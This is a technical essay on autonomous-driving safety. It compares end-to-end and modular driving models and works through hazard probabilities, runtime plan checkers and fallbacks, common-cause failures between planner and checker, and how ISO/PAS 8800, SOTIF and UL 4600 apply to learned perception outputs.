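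Another of Elluswamy's examples is an argument against hand-written costs, but not against two-stage systems with a learned planner. A car meets a large puddle and has to choose between driving through it and briefly using the oncoming lane. Elluswamy argues that no programmer could write down the right cost for each option. But a readable list could include the puddle, the oncoming traffic and how far the car can see, and a learned planner could pick up the trade-off from human driving.

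Cost also favours a single network. Kendall emphasises that Wayve can enter a new city without first mapping it in detail or writing rules for its peculiarities. Recorded driving already includes the driver's steering and braking, but boxes around objects must be added in a separate step, which is a further expense. Waymo reduces that expense with automatic labelling.

Companies on both sides cite speed. Elluswamy says that a single network has a predictable response time, while Understanding AI points out that a model like Gemini can have a long and unpredictable one. Both can be right, because a network that outputs only an action does the same amount of computation each time, while a model that writes text takes longer when it writes more. To show why speed matters, Dolgov gives the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car.

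The main reason for keeping structure is that it makes faults easier to find, as Elluswamy concedes. But he argues that a single large model avoids the "whack-a-mole" problem, where fixing one fault causes another, because developers can train it on all the difficult cases at once. Retraining shared weights can still worsen other behaviour, as happened to tracking in UniAD and SparseDrive. Elluswamy accepts that developers need thorough evaluation to catch such regressions before release.

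Waymo also says that explicit objects make large simulations more efficient and provide signals that its developers can verify when they evaluate and train the model. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the question, told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he wouldn't call either technology safer than the other.

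In some countries, regulators do not seem to have required a readable interface before approving a system. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that Tesla had convinced the authorities of its system's safety and begun to offer it in the Netherlands, Estonia and Lithuania. He did not say what part, if any, the intermediate outputs played in those approvals.

### Display, diagnosis and safety argument

Companies can show intermediate outputs to the driver, use them to diagnose faults, or cite them in a safety argument, and each use requires different evidence.

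A display has to be accurate and up to date, but the plan doesn't have to depend on what it shows. The screen could show the pedestrian at the van because a perception head detected her, while the planner makes no use of that detection. This can be dangerous when a human is supervising because, as Atakishiyev and colleagues point out, a takeover usually lasts only a few seconds. If she steps out 18 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h and the system doesn't brake, a driver who reacts within a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops within 12.7 metres. A driver who sees her on the screen and waits one more second for the car to respond hits her at about 25 km/h.

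For diagnosis, an intermediate output only has to help engineers decide where to look. Elluswamy describes a car that parks too close to a white car, and says engineers can check whether the model reconstructed the white car's shape correctly. If it didn't, they may collect more scenes of that kind and retrain. This diagnosis is mistaken if the planner had good information despite the faulty reconstruction, but the harm is mostly wasted work as long as the engineers test the retrained model before releasing it.

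A safety argument has no such margin, because a mistaken claim about the pedestrian's box can leave a dangerous car on the road. The developer has to show either that the planner responds correctly to the output or that some other component acts on it. Explanations in words need the same support. Daws (2026), in *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions*, reports that Motional and MIT researchers have built a system that explains a car's decisions in real time, but an immediate explanation can still give the wrong cause. *AutoE2E* criticizes research on driving models with language more generally, saying that it "mostly assumes rather than runs" the check that a reasoning trace corresponds to the action.

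Neither Elluswamy's talks nor Waymo's two posts describe an experiment that changes an intermediate output and recomputes the plan. The companies may have run such experiments internally. Outsiders cannot tell which heads run in a production car, whether its screen shows everything the perception heads detect, or what the planner would do if a bounding box were missing.

Someone with access to a car and a test track can still compare the display with the car's behavior. They could pull a dummy pedestrian out from behind a van many times, in different light, while filming the screen and recording the braking. If the car brakes for the dummy in runs where the screen never shows it, the display omits something that affects the plan. But if the dummy appears on the screen and the car brakes in every run, the test cannot establish whether the planner uses the displayed box.

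## What accurate outputs prove about the plan, and checks at run time

A developer who tests a model's pedestrian detector on labelled recordings learns how often it misses someone. A safety argument needs to establish how often the car endangers someone. The two figures are related by

P(hazard) = P(hazard | miss) P(miss) + P(hazard | correct) P(correct)

Each probability is per encounter with a pedestrian, and a hazard means the car hits her or passes closer than a set limit. Testing the detection head measures P(miss), which also gives P(correct), but it does not measure P(hazard | correct), the chance that the car endangers a pedestrian the head has detected.

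The chance of hitting an object the model has detected can be very high. In the *NeuroNCAP* tests with the occupancy optimiser off, UniAD failed to detect the stationary car only about 3 per cent of the time. Even if every one of those failures had caused a crash, UniAD would still have hit the car in about 87 per cent of the cases where it detected the car.

### Bounding the planner's response

In a modular stack, engineers can bound P(hazard | correct) by analysing the planner alone, because the planner's only information about the pedestrian is her entry in the object list. Czarnecki, in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, divides the safety argument this way, into guaranteed performance for perception and guaranteed performance for planning and control. One of his sample requirements is that the car detect pedestrians on the road within 10 metres, with a delay of at most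 half a second and a miss probability of at most 10⁻⁹. Testing alone could not demonstrate that miss probability, since it would take about three billion detections without a miss.

Engineers can also test a modular planner on faulty object lists. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes perception error models, which give a planner in simulation realistic detection errors without simulating light or sensor physics.

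Neither method works when the planner has a bypass, which lets it use information that isn't in the intermediate outputs. The planners in UniAD and PARA-Drive use the bird's-eye-view (BEV) feature, which can vary in many ways while the pedestrian's box stays correct. Estimating P(hazard | correct) therefore requires running the whole model on images.

Suppose the target is at most one hazard in 10,000 encounters, the head misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and half of those misses lead to a hazard. Misses then cause 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 hazards per encounter, which is half the target. The other 0.00005 is left for encounters in which the head detects the pedestrian correctly.

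If n independent tests all pass, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure probability p.

| What the engineer tests in closed loop | Permitted probability of a hazard | Encounters needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system, directly | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
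| Encounters with correct detection, given the miss rate above | 0.00005 | 60,000 |
| Encounters with correct detection, given a head that never misses | 0.0001 | 30,000 |

Using the head's test results has doubled the driving required. In general, the engineer needs 3/(T − m) encounters, where T is the target and m is the part of it taken up by misses. This is at least the 3/T needed to test the whole system directly, however accurate the head is.

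Head accuracy reduces the driving tests needed only when engineers can separately bound how often the planner responds unsafely. If analysis shows that the planner endangers a correctly detected pedestrian at most once in 100,000 encounters, the total risk per encounter is at most 0.00005 + 0.00001 = 0.00006, which meets the target. The engineers would still drive the car to check the analysis's assumptions, but they wouldn't need 30,000 encounters to establish the figure.

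The example assumes that encounters are independent and occur in the same proportions as on the road. It also treats the miss rate and the share of harmful misses as known. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes another 30,000 labelled encounters, which can come from recordings. Two bounds that each hold with 95 per cent confidence are only guaranteed to hold together with 90 per cent confidence. If the developer cannot justify assuming that half of all misses are harmless, misses may use up the entire target.

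A head's accuracy score should also count a detection as correct only if it comes early enough for the car to stop. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models hazards that the car detects on time, detects late or overlooks. It also allows for accidents after timely detection, for example when another vehicle cuts in closely. Its rate for fast driving between intersections implies that an overlooked hazard remains undetected for 0.8 seconds on average before the car detects it or crashes, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 12 metres.

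### Checking the plan before the car follows it

A developer who cannot bound the planner's response can add a component simple enough to analyse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a common arrangement with a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer proposes a plan, the checker examines the doer's intermediate and final outputs, and a selector either approves the plan or switches to a minimal-risk alternative:

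executed plan = τ if V(τ, b) = pass, and the fallback otherwise

Here τ is the proposed plan, b is the list of detected boxes and V is the checking rule. As with a monitor added to PARA-Drive, the boxes now constrain the car's motion even if the planner does not use them. If the boxes are correct, a hazard can arise only if the rule accepts a dangerous plan or the fallback fails, and engineers can analyse both failures without understanding the planner.

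The most direct rule is to check whether the car's outline, at each future position, overlaps an occupied cell or another road user's predicted box at that time. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for the next three seconds. It enlarges the boxes to allow for forecasting errors, by 50 per cent for pedestrians and by up to 100 per cent for other vehicles. It registers an alarm only if the predicted time to collision does not increase from one frame to the next, and takes control after about four alarms in five frames.

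Another rule uses time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. At 30 km/h, a pedestrian 18 metres ahead is 2.2 seconds away, so a two-second limit would trigger braking after the car travels another 1.3 metres. But braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 100 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in two seconds but needs 77 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s².

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from 2017, avoids this problem by calculating the distance needed to stop. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, use this version for an obstacle that is stationary or moving away:

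d_safe = v²/(2a) − v_obs²/(2a_obs) + vδ

Here v is the car's speed, a is its assumed braking rate, and δ is the delay before it brakes. The middle term allows for the distance a moving obstacle covers while it brakes. For a pedestrian standing still, the safe distance at 30 km/h is 11.1 metres if a is 5 m/s² and δ is half a second.

Their guard reads the detections, a semantic map and the waypoints that a trained driving model already outputs, along with radar. It changes the model's throttle, brake and steering command as little as its rules allow. For several hazards it first calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop, v_stop = √(2ad), and then limits the command to

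u ≤ (v_stop − v)/v_c

where u runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and v_c sets how strongly the guard reacts. With a pedestrian standing 6 metres ahead, v_stop is 7.7 m/s. If the car is travelling at 8.3 m/s and v_c is 4 m/s, u can be at most −0.15. This is light braking, although the car would need to average 5.8 m/s² to stop in time. The rule therefore depends on the limit tightening quickly enough as the car approaches, and on the buffer built into the distance. For obstacles on the planned path, the guard adds a stricter limit at close range.

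The guard checks only for obstacles inside a corridor around the planned path, so a parked car at the kerb does not trigger braking. It narrows the corridor when the waypoints move sideways, to avoid blocking a sensible manoeuvre around an obstacle. In those scenes, the check depends partly on the plan it is meant to test.

The fallback may simply brake, but a car that stops behind a parked van may never get past it. Wang and colleagues search for a route around the obstacle and set the speed with a standard car-following formula. Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, switch to a conventional planner that minimises risk along its path. *AutoAgent0* (2026) asks a vision-language model to choose a manoeuvre such as reversing or passing on the left, and checks the resulting trajectory before the car follows it. A typical request to the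 default model takes 4.7 seconds, so the car needs a safer way to react in the meantime.

### Collisions prevented and false alarms

All these results come from simulation, and the figures for *AutoAgent0* are for its checker with braking as the only fallback.

| Checker and driving model | Information for the check | Collisions without it | Collisions with it | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
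| Wang and colleagues, UniAD | Separate network, cameras | 10.66 per km | 4.90 per km | 34% of takeovers unnecessary |
| *AutoAgent0*, SparseDriveV2 | Separate detector, cameras and lidar | 0.445 per route | 0.095 per route | Route success down from 63.4% to 60.0% |
| Janssen and colleagues, TransFuser++ | The model's own boxes and the simulator's true data | 48 in 160 scenes | 5 in 160 scenes | 7 new crashes into trees or fences |

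Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report that their guard reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53 per cent and raised success by 15 per cent, without changing the driving score.

The results of Wang and colleagues also show how the car drives when perception is correct. When they gave the checker the simulator's true positions, UniAD still had 3.90 collisions per kilometre, so roughly four-fifths of the collisions that remained with the ordinary checker would have occurred even with perfect perception. Their safety proof assumes accurate perception and vehicle dynamics, and it covers only the hazards they define. For the fallback, it guarantees only that the car will not stall or hit the back of anything it is following. The fallback's speed formula also sets comfortable braking at 20 m/s², more than twice what an ordinary car can manage on dry tarmac.

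Some of the improvement comes from better driving after the takeover. Wang and colleagues' system also takes over when UniAD gets stuck, which cut stalls from 2.30 to 0.61 per kilometre and helped raise the success rate from 14.09 to 39.55 per cent.

False alarms matter because a checker runs so often. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 3.6 unnecessary interventions an hour. Requiring several alarms before intervening reduces this number but delays the response. In a ten-route test with UniAD, a checker that took over after a single alarm detected every crash, but only 30 per cent of its takeovers were necessary. Waiting for eight alarms in ten frames raised that figure to 60 per cent, but the checker missed half of the violations. At the chosen setting, it caught every violation and 67 per cent of takeovers were necessary. The perception network behind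 these checks takes about 0.37 seconds per frame, so four new checks in a row would take about 1.5 seconds on that hardware, during which a car at 30 km/h would travel 12 metres.

Researchers also have to decide whether a takeover was necessary, even though a successful one prevents the outcome that would have shown it was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites an approach that records simulated drives with the monitor off and then replays them with it on, so the recordings show what would have happened without the monitor.

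In *AutoAgent0*, checking alone prevented most collisions but left many cars stuck. Correcting the detections with further checks raised success to 74.0 per cent, and adding the recovery manoeuvres raised it to 83.4 per cent. But collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, because cars that move past an obstacle have more chances to hit something than cars that stop.

In a comparison on 160 routes, adding an RSS checker lowered the success rate from 63.8 to 55.6 per cent. This probably understates what RSS can do, because the test accepted the checker's braking plan only if it scored better than the original plan. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the braking plan scored lower, so the car kept the original plan and later hit something. A rule that another score can overrule acts only as a penalty, so it has the same weakness as the soft occupancy costs in P3 and MP3.

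Janssen and colleagues tested only one kind of emergency, another vehicle running a red light. They report an 89 per cent drop in vehicle collisions, but total crashes, including the new ones, fell by 75 per cent, from 48 to 12. TransFuser v6, a newer driving model without a checker, hit the other vehicle in 8 of the same scenes and had no other crashes. Janssen and colleagues' system also ran slower than real time.

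### When the planner and the checker fail together

The main objection to checking a plan against the model's own heads is that they may miss the same things as the planner. If low sun keeps the pedestrian from appearing in the shared features, the head outputs no box, the planner continues ahead, and the checker detects no conflict. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Let p be the probability that the planner proposes a dangerous plan, and q the probability that the checker would pass it in that scene. If ρ is the correlation between the two failures, the probability of both is

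P(both) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

Suppose p and q are both 1 in 1,000. If the failures are uncorrelated, they occur together in one encounter per million. A correlation of 0.01 raises this to about 11 per million, and a correlation of 0.3 to about 300 per million.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) measured correlations between the errors of simple neural networks that processed data from the same sensor. It found that these correlations were not generally low, and it warned against assuming independence even when the networks use different data sources. The results are preliminary and do not directly cover combinations of camera, lidar and radar.

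The objection does not apply to failures that occur after detection. The simple braking rule in *NeuroNCAP* prevented most of UniAD's crashes into stationary cars using only UniAD's own detections, so preventing those crashes did not require a separate perception network. One is needed when the hazard is missing from the shared features or from the sensor data they are computed from.

| Information for the checker | Planner ignores a detected pedestrian | Shared features lose her | Glare blinds the cameras | Software delays all sensor data |
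|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driving model's own heads | Can help | Cannot help | Cannot help | Cannot help |
| Separate network, same cameras | Can help | Can help | Cannot help | Cannot help |
| Separate network, radar or lidar | Can help | Can help | Can help | Cannot help |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains why using different kinds of sensors may not be enough. Radar can still measure distance when sunlight blinds a camera, but a software fault can freeze or delay the data before the perception system combines them. A checker therefore needs to verify the age of its data as well as their content. A knock that shifts a sensor can also combine with bad weather to produce errors that look like ordinary clutter.

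The published experiments suggest how much common causes matter. Wang and colleagues used a separate BEVFormer network for their checker, but UniAD's encoder also comes from BEVFormer and uses the same kind of camera input. Replacing the checker's perception with true positions prevented another 1.00 collision per kilometre for UniAD, but only 0.12 for TCP, which has a different design. Shared weaknesses would produce this difference, but a comparison of two driving models cannot establish the cause.

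The full *AutoAgent0* system reduced the failure rate by about 54 per cent for UniAD and 55 per cent for SparseDriveV2. Its detector comes from another driving model, BridgeDrive. When BridgeDrive was driving, the system apparently checked it with much of BridgeDrive's own perception, and the failure rate fell by only 35 per cent. BridgeDrive already succeeded on 85 per cent of routes, so its remaining failures may also have been harder to prevent.

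A cleaner experiment would run one planner over the same routes twice, first with a checker that uses the planner's own heads and then with the same checker on a separate perception channel. The difference in results would measure how much sharing a network with the planner weakens the checker.

Several designs reduce that sharing. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues use radar to find solid objects of any kind, including debris that the camera network has no class for. Czarnecki describes a secondary path that detects static obstacles from lidar without machine learning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) has two independent perception paths and excludes a perception model when its output is inconsistent with the others. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a simpler monitor that checks the positions and speeds an RSS rule receives,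 but it needs a redundant sensor source to find missed or false objects.

A learned monitor can also estimate the risk without checking the bounding boxes. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* trains a monitor to predict from the planner's outputs which plans are likely to cause a collision, and uses that estimate to trigger braking. The monitor doesn't rely on accurate forecasts of other road users, but its estimate is also learned, so engineers have to validate it too. Such a monitor may also learn little more than the link between speed and crashes. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore tests whether internal features improve the prediction of failures when the monitor already has the car's motion and planned path.

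### Using disagreements after the drive

A disagreement between an output and the plan is useful even if the car does not act on it. Four combinations are possible when a pedestrian steps out from behind the van:

| Logged box | Plan | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Brakes | Whether the box or something else caused the braking |
| Present | Drives on | The planner, and why any checker let the plan through |
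| Missing | Brakes | A bypass, or another reason to brake |
| Missing | Drives on | The shared features and the sensors |

A manufacturer can count the two kinds of disagreement per thousand kilometres. A sudden rise after a software update would be a warning, even without a crash. But the case in the last row produces no disagreement, so the count would miss the common-cause failures described above. To detect those, the manufacturer needs another source of information, such as a separate sensor or a person who labels the recording.

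Disagreements between sensors can fill part of that gap. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a camera detector with a lidar detector object by object and relates their disagreements to the objects' attributes. If the camera detector often misses pedestrians at dusk whom the lidar detector finds, developers know which recordings to label and add to the training data. The system in *Connected Dependability Cage* automatically saves sensor data and perception results when it encounters an unusual scene, so developers can use them for retraining.

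*CorrectAD* (2025) classifies failures by cause after they happen. It gives a vision-language model six camera views and the failed plan, and asks whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the collision. The answers can help developers choose new training scenes, but they are guesses, because the vision-language model does not test them by changing something in the driving model and observing the effect.

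After a crash, investigators need the original plan, the detection boxes, the checker's decision and the command that reached the brakes, all with accurate timestamps. If the guard described by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues intervened, investigators can use the log to identify the rule that changed the command. If no checker intervened, a correct box around a pedestrian shows that the detection head found her, but not why the planner did not respond to her.

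Two drives through the same scene in *AutoAgent0* show how a checker's log can help explain a crash. In one, a monitor based on the planner's uncertainty warned of a pedestrian in the lane, but the warning did not last for the three consecutive updates needed to trigger braking, and the car hit the pedestrian. In the other, the RSS checker stopped the car. The monitor's log lets investigators see that there was a warning and that the rule for acting on it was too slow, which they could not tell just from the car's failure to brake.

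## What ISO/PAS 8800, SOTIF and UL 4600 ask of learned outputs

A carmaker that cites a detection head's results in a safety case has to fit them to the standards assessors use. Those standards rarely mention end-to-end models by name, so much depends on what an engineer counts as a "component".

### The standards and their status

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions such as a short circuit or a software bug. But a detector that works as designed can still miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448:2022 covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. In SOTIF terms, a functional insufficiency is a limitation of the system, such as poor detection of people in dark coats, and a triggering condition is a circumstance, such as dusk, that turns the limitation into dangerous behaviour.

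*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer applies SOTIF. If an event could injure someone and people cannot generally control it, the developer must assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver, and then turn that criterion into measurable targets for each class of scenario.

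One example is a hands-off driving feature that a perception module wrongly offers on an unsuitable road. The feature gets no safety integrity level under ISO 26262, partly because the situation is rare and the driver remains responsible, but SOTIF still requires a risk assessment. The same could apply to a perception head that the planner never reads, if the car uses that head to decide when to offer hands-off driving.

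ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI in series-production road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour that results from errors or insufficient outputs of "AI elements", such as the trained model or the AI system. It leaves vehicle hazard analysis to other standards. ISO explains that AI applications vary too widely and change too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document focuses on principles for "a project-specific assurance argument".

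ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. The first edition, from December 2024, is still in force, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. The two preliminary projects listed as its successors, 8800-1 and 8800-2, have the status "abandon", so it is unclear what form the revision will take.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is an American standard that gives criteria for judging whether the safety case for an autonomous vehicle or other autonomous product is acceptable. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard contains no process or requirements for constructing the safety argument.

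Developers can also use AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on machine learning in autonomous systems, though it isn't a standard. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety argument, safety requirements, data, model development, verification and deployment.

### The clauses that bear on intermediate outputs

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) extracts requirements for explanations from AMLAS and the three ISO documents. The table separates what Priyadershi, Abbaspour and their colleagues say the clauses cover from what they infer for particular outputs or explanation methods.

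| Subject | Clause | What it covers | What commentators infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 9 | Deriving safety requirements for the AI system | Numerical limits for a particular perception output |
| Triggering conditions | ISO 21448, clause 7 | Identifying the conditions that trigger hazards | An explanation method should be able to list them |
| Error propagation | ISO/PAS 8800, clauses 6.7.1 and 13.3 | A model of how errors spread; a required analysis of AI errors, faults and insufficiencies | The analysis needs causal evidence in the statistical sense |
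| Explainability | ISO/PAS 8800, Annex D | Explainability as a safety-related property, in an informative annex | Some stages need causal explanations |
| Monitoring | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14 | Safety measures in operation and re-evaluation of the argument | A continuously updated safety indicator |

Clause 6.7.1, as Priyadershi and colleagues quote it, describes how "the AI error of an AI component can propagate through the AI system". In a modular stack, for example, low sun can cause a missing bounding box, which causes the planner to drive on. Errors can't follow this path in PARA-Drive because its planner never receives a box.

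ISO/PAS 8800 also has an annex on identifying software units in neural network systems. It could help a developer decide whether to treat a detection head as a unit, but because the annex is informative, it does not require anyone to divide an end-to-end model in a particular way.

Loba and colleagues take a distinction between risk arguments and confidence arguments from earlier work on safety cases, and it is more useful for deciding where a head's results belong. In a risk argument, the developer explains how it has reduced the risk, and everything included "must have a direct role as part of the causal chain to the hazard". In a confidence argument, the developer explains why assessors should trust the risk argument. By this rule, the accuracy of an accompanying head does not belong in the risk argument, but it can support the confidence argument, for example by showing that the shared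 features contain information about pedestrians.

Monitoring raises the same problem. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that test whether claims in the safety case still hold. A manufacturer might compare the head's boxes with lidar and set a limit on how many pedestrians it misses per thousand encounters. If the head exceeds that limit, the claim about it is false. The implications for the car's braking depend on whether anything in the car acts on the boxes.

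### From a safety goal to a testable output

Abbaspour and colleagues show how to derive requirements for one perception output, which reports whether the car is on a road where its automated driving feature may operate. They turn a general SOTIF requirement to use diverse sensing into nine specific ones. For example, the output must be correct at least 99 per cent of the time in normal day and night driving, and a 5-metre error in the satellite position must reduce its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. If its confidence drops below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

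Writing limits for a readable output also makes mistakes in the limits easier to find. The same list allows at most one false classification in ten hours. The module produces at least five outputs a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99 per cent accuracy limit would allow at least 1,800 errors in that time. The two limits are compatible only if the stricter one overrides the other, or if a long run of wrong outputs counts as one false classification.

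"Detect a pedestrian in the path within 40 m" needs the same treatment. Suppose the car travels at 60 km/h, starts to brake after half a second and then decelerates at 5 m/s². It covers 8.3 metres before braking and 27.8 metres while braking, a total of 36.1 metres. Detection at 40 metres leaves a margin of 3.9 metres.

The developer still has to specify how quickly and reliably the system must detect the pedestrian. The requirement might be for the output to represent any pedestrian in the path up to 40 metres away within 0.3 seconds, with a position error of at most 0.5 metres. The 0.3-second limit leaves 0.2 seconds for the planner and the brakes to respond. The requirement might also permit one miss in 10,000 encounters.

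### The 40-metre requirement in three systems

In a modular stack, the developer allocates the detection requirement to the detector and a matching braking requirement to the planner. When the planner receives a box in the path within 40 metres, it must command 5 m/s² of braking soon enough for the brakes to act within the remaining 0.2 seconds. Engineers test the detector on labelled recordings and the planner on invented boxes, including some that are half a metre out of place. They then test the two together, since the connection between them can also be faulty.

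Abbaspour and colleagues emphasise that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for links in both directions between safety requirements and data requirements. If a detector misses people at dusk, an engineer can follow the links from the failed test to the training set and find that it contains too few dusk scenes, or follow them the other way to the hazard that the misses could cause.

With PARA-Drive or another design that has an accompanying head, the developer can write the same requirement for the head, test it on the same recordings and get the same pass. But the planner's requirement has no equivalent, because the planner doesn't take a box as input, so engineers can test braking only on the whole model.

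Some traceability remains. Adding dusk scenes to the training data may improve both the head and the planner through their shared features. But a better test result for the head does not show that the planner improved, and nothing links the head's requirement to the hazard. The developer can restore that link by adding a checker that brakes when the head detects a pedestrian. The head would then have its own safety requirement, because ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly covers AI used as a safety mechanism.

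The third system predicts an occupancy grid and rejects any trajectory through a cell with an occupancy probability of 0.5 or more. Its occupancy output is constraining because the planner cannot choose a rejected trajectory, even if it also receives sensor features through a bypass. The developer can require a probability of at least 0.5 in the pedestrian's cells, with the same limits on distance, delay and misses. Engineers can test the rejection rule separately by adding invented pedestrians to a grid.

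The car can still hit her even if both parts pass, because the rule checks nothing beyond the planning horizon. With a two-second horizon, a car at 60 km/h can keep going straight until she is 33.3 metres away, but it needs 36.1 metres to stop. The planner therefore needs its own requirement, for example that the car must be able to stop safely from the end of every accepted trajectory.

| | Modular stack | Accompanying head | Constraining grid with hard rejection |
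|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Detector and planner each have a requirement | Only the head has one, and meeting it does not limit the hazard | Grid and rejection rule each have a requirement |
| Verification | Detector and planner separately, then together | Head separately; braking only with the whole model | Grid and rule separately, then the whole model |
| Traceability | From hazard to data and back | Broken between head and plan | Intact for the rejection rule |

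Retraining the whole network invalidates the grid's earlier test results, a problem that the modular stack avoids. With a weaker constraint, such as UniAD's optimiser, traceability is lost again, because the car can follow a path through a pedestrian that the model predicted correctly.

### A rubric for explanation methods

Priyadershi and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, turned the requirements they extracted into 19 criteria across seven stages: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, runtime monitoring and incident investigation. They then scored six explanation methods. A method gets 2 points if its type of output can satisfy a criterion, 1 if it can partly satisfy it and 0 if it cannot. The quality of a particular explanation doesn't affect the score.

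| Method | What it produces | Satisfied | Partly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | A graph of causes and effects, with their sizes | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | The path of an effect through a system | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that would change the result | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A ranking of the inputs by influence | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written rationale | A sentence giving a reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
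| GradCAM | A heatmap over the image | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The scoring relies on Judea Pearl's distinction between association and intervention. A method that only records associations cannot show what an intervention would do. Even an accurate ranking of inputs does not identify cause and effect.

For each stage with a set of criteria C, the gap between causal and other methods is

Δ = (best causal score − best other score) / (2|C|)

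Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8 points. The structural causal model gets 8 and the best other method gets 3, a gap of 62.5 per cent. The gap is 50 per cent for data management and incident investigation, and zero or less for the other four stages. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that a stage needs causal methods if the gap is at least 30 per cent. Any threshold above zero and up to 50 per cent would give the same three stages.

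This result depends partly on how the researchers read the standards. They took "causal" to refer to interventions in Pearl's sense, and they took a requirement to identify insufficiencies in data to cover under-represented triggering conditions. They acknowledge that other readings would favour particular methods less. They also did the scoring themselves, and plan to have outside raters repeat it.

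A practical objection to their reading of "causal" is that an engineer can draw a directed chain from low sun to a collision in a fault tree without any of the six explanation methods. Abbaspour and colleagues list fault trees and similar engineering analyses among the methods for finding AI errors under ISO/PAS 8800. The engineer would still need evidence that each link in the chain is real, but that evidence could come from component tests.

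### What the trial on 1,996 clips found

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the methods on an NVIDIA driving model that generates written rationales. They applied seven disturbances at several strengths to 1,996 recorded clips, giving 79,840 cases including the undisturbed clips. The action stated in the rationale changed in 10.1 per cent of cases with motion blur and 21.0 per cent with altered brightness. The rates for the other disturbances were between these two.

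A stable rationale was weak evidence of a stable plan. In the quarter of disturbed cases where the trajectory moved most, any part of the rationale changed in only 48.4 per cent. In one case, a brightness disturbance moved the trajectory by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal, but the rationale stayed the same. SHAP ranked the disturbance eighth among possible influences.

The structural causal model, which scored highest on the rubric, contained a path from the disturbance to the trajectory for only three of the seven disturbances: brightness, darkness and image noise. A looser statistical threshold added fog. Motion blur, rain and blocked sensors never appeared in the graph. Attempts to identify the root cause from later signals alone were right 30.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than always guessing the most common answer, which was right 30.8 per cent of the time.

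Simply comparing disturbed clips with clean ones revealed effects for all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues call this comparison correlational, which seems too modest. They applied the disturbances to the same clips, so the comparison is an experiment that measures how each disturbance changes the trajectory. Editing a bounding box and recomputing the plan is an experiment of the same kind. The rubric has no column for such direct tests, although they produce the interventional evidence it requires.

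The rubric doesn't score detection heads either, but two of its criteria can be applied to them. The scores below extend the rubric and do not come from Priyadershi and colleagues.

| Criterion | Accompanying head | Sole path to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| H1: a directed chain from a condition to hazardous behaviour | Failed: the boxes have no causal link to the plan | Partly: the architecture supplies the link from box to plan, but not the cause of a missing box |
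| I1: locating the fault | Partly: a missing box suggests where to look | Satisfied at the level of modules: a missing box points to perception, and a correct one to the planner |

The two systems could output identical lists of boxes. Their scores differ because of how each planner uses the boxes, and an assessor cannot learn this from the type of output alone.

### Safety analyses of end-to-end systems

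*UniSTPA* adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which models a system as a control loop to identify commands that could be unsafe. *UniSTPA* divides the driving model, which ordinary STPA would treat as a single component, into three: perception, navigation, and prediction with planning. It also extends the analysis to data collection, training, verification and deployment.

Its example is a Level 3 highway pilot, which drives itself but can ask the driver to take over. The system might fail to detect small objects on the road. The analysis traces this to too few training examples, poor labels or a network that cannot extract small features, and derives a requirement for each cause. It also considers delays in passing information between modules. While the car drives, separate monitors check its motion, perception and trajectory, and can respond with anything from a takeover request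 to switching the system off.

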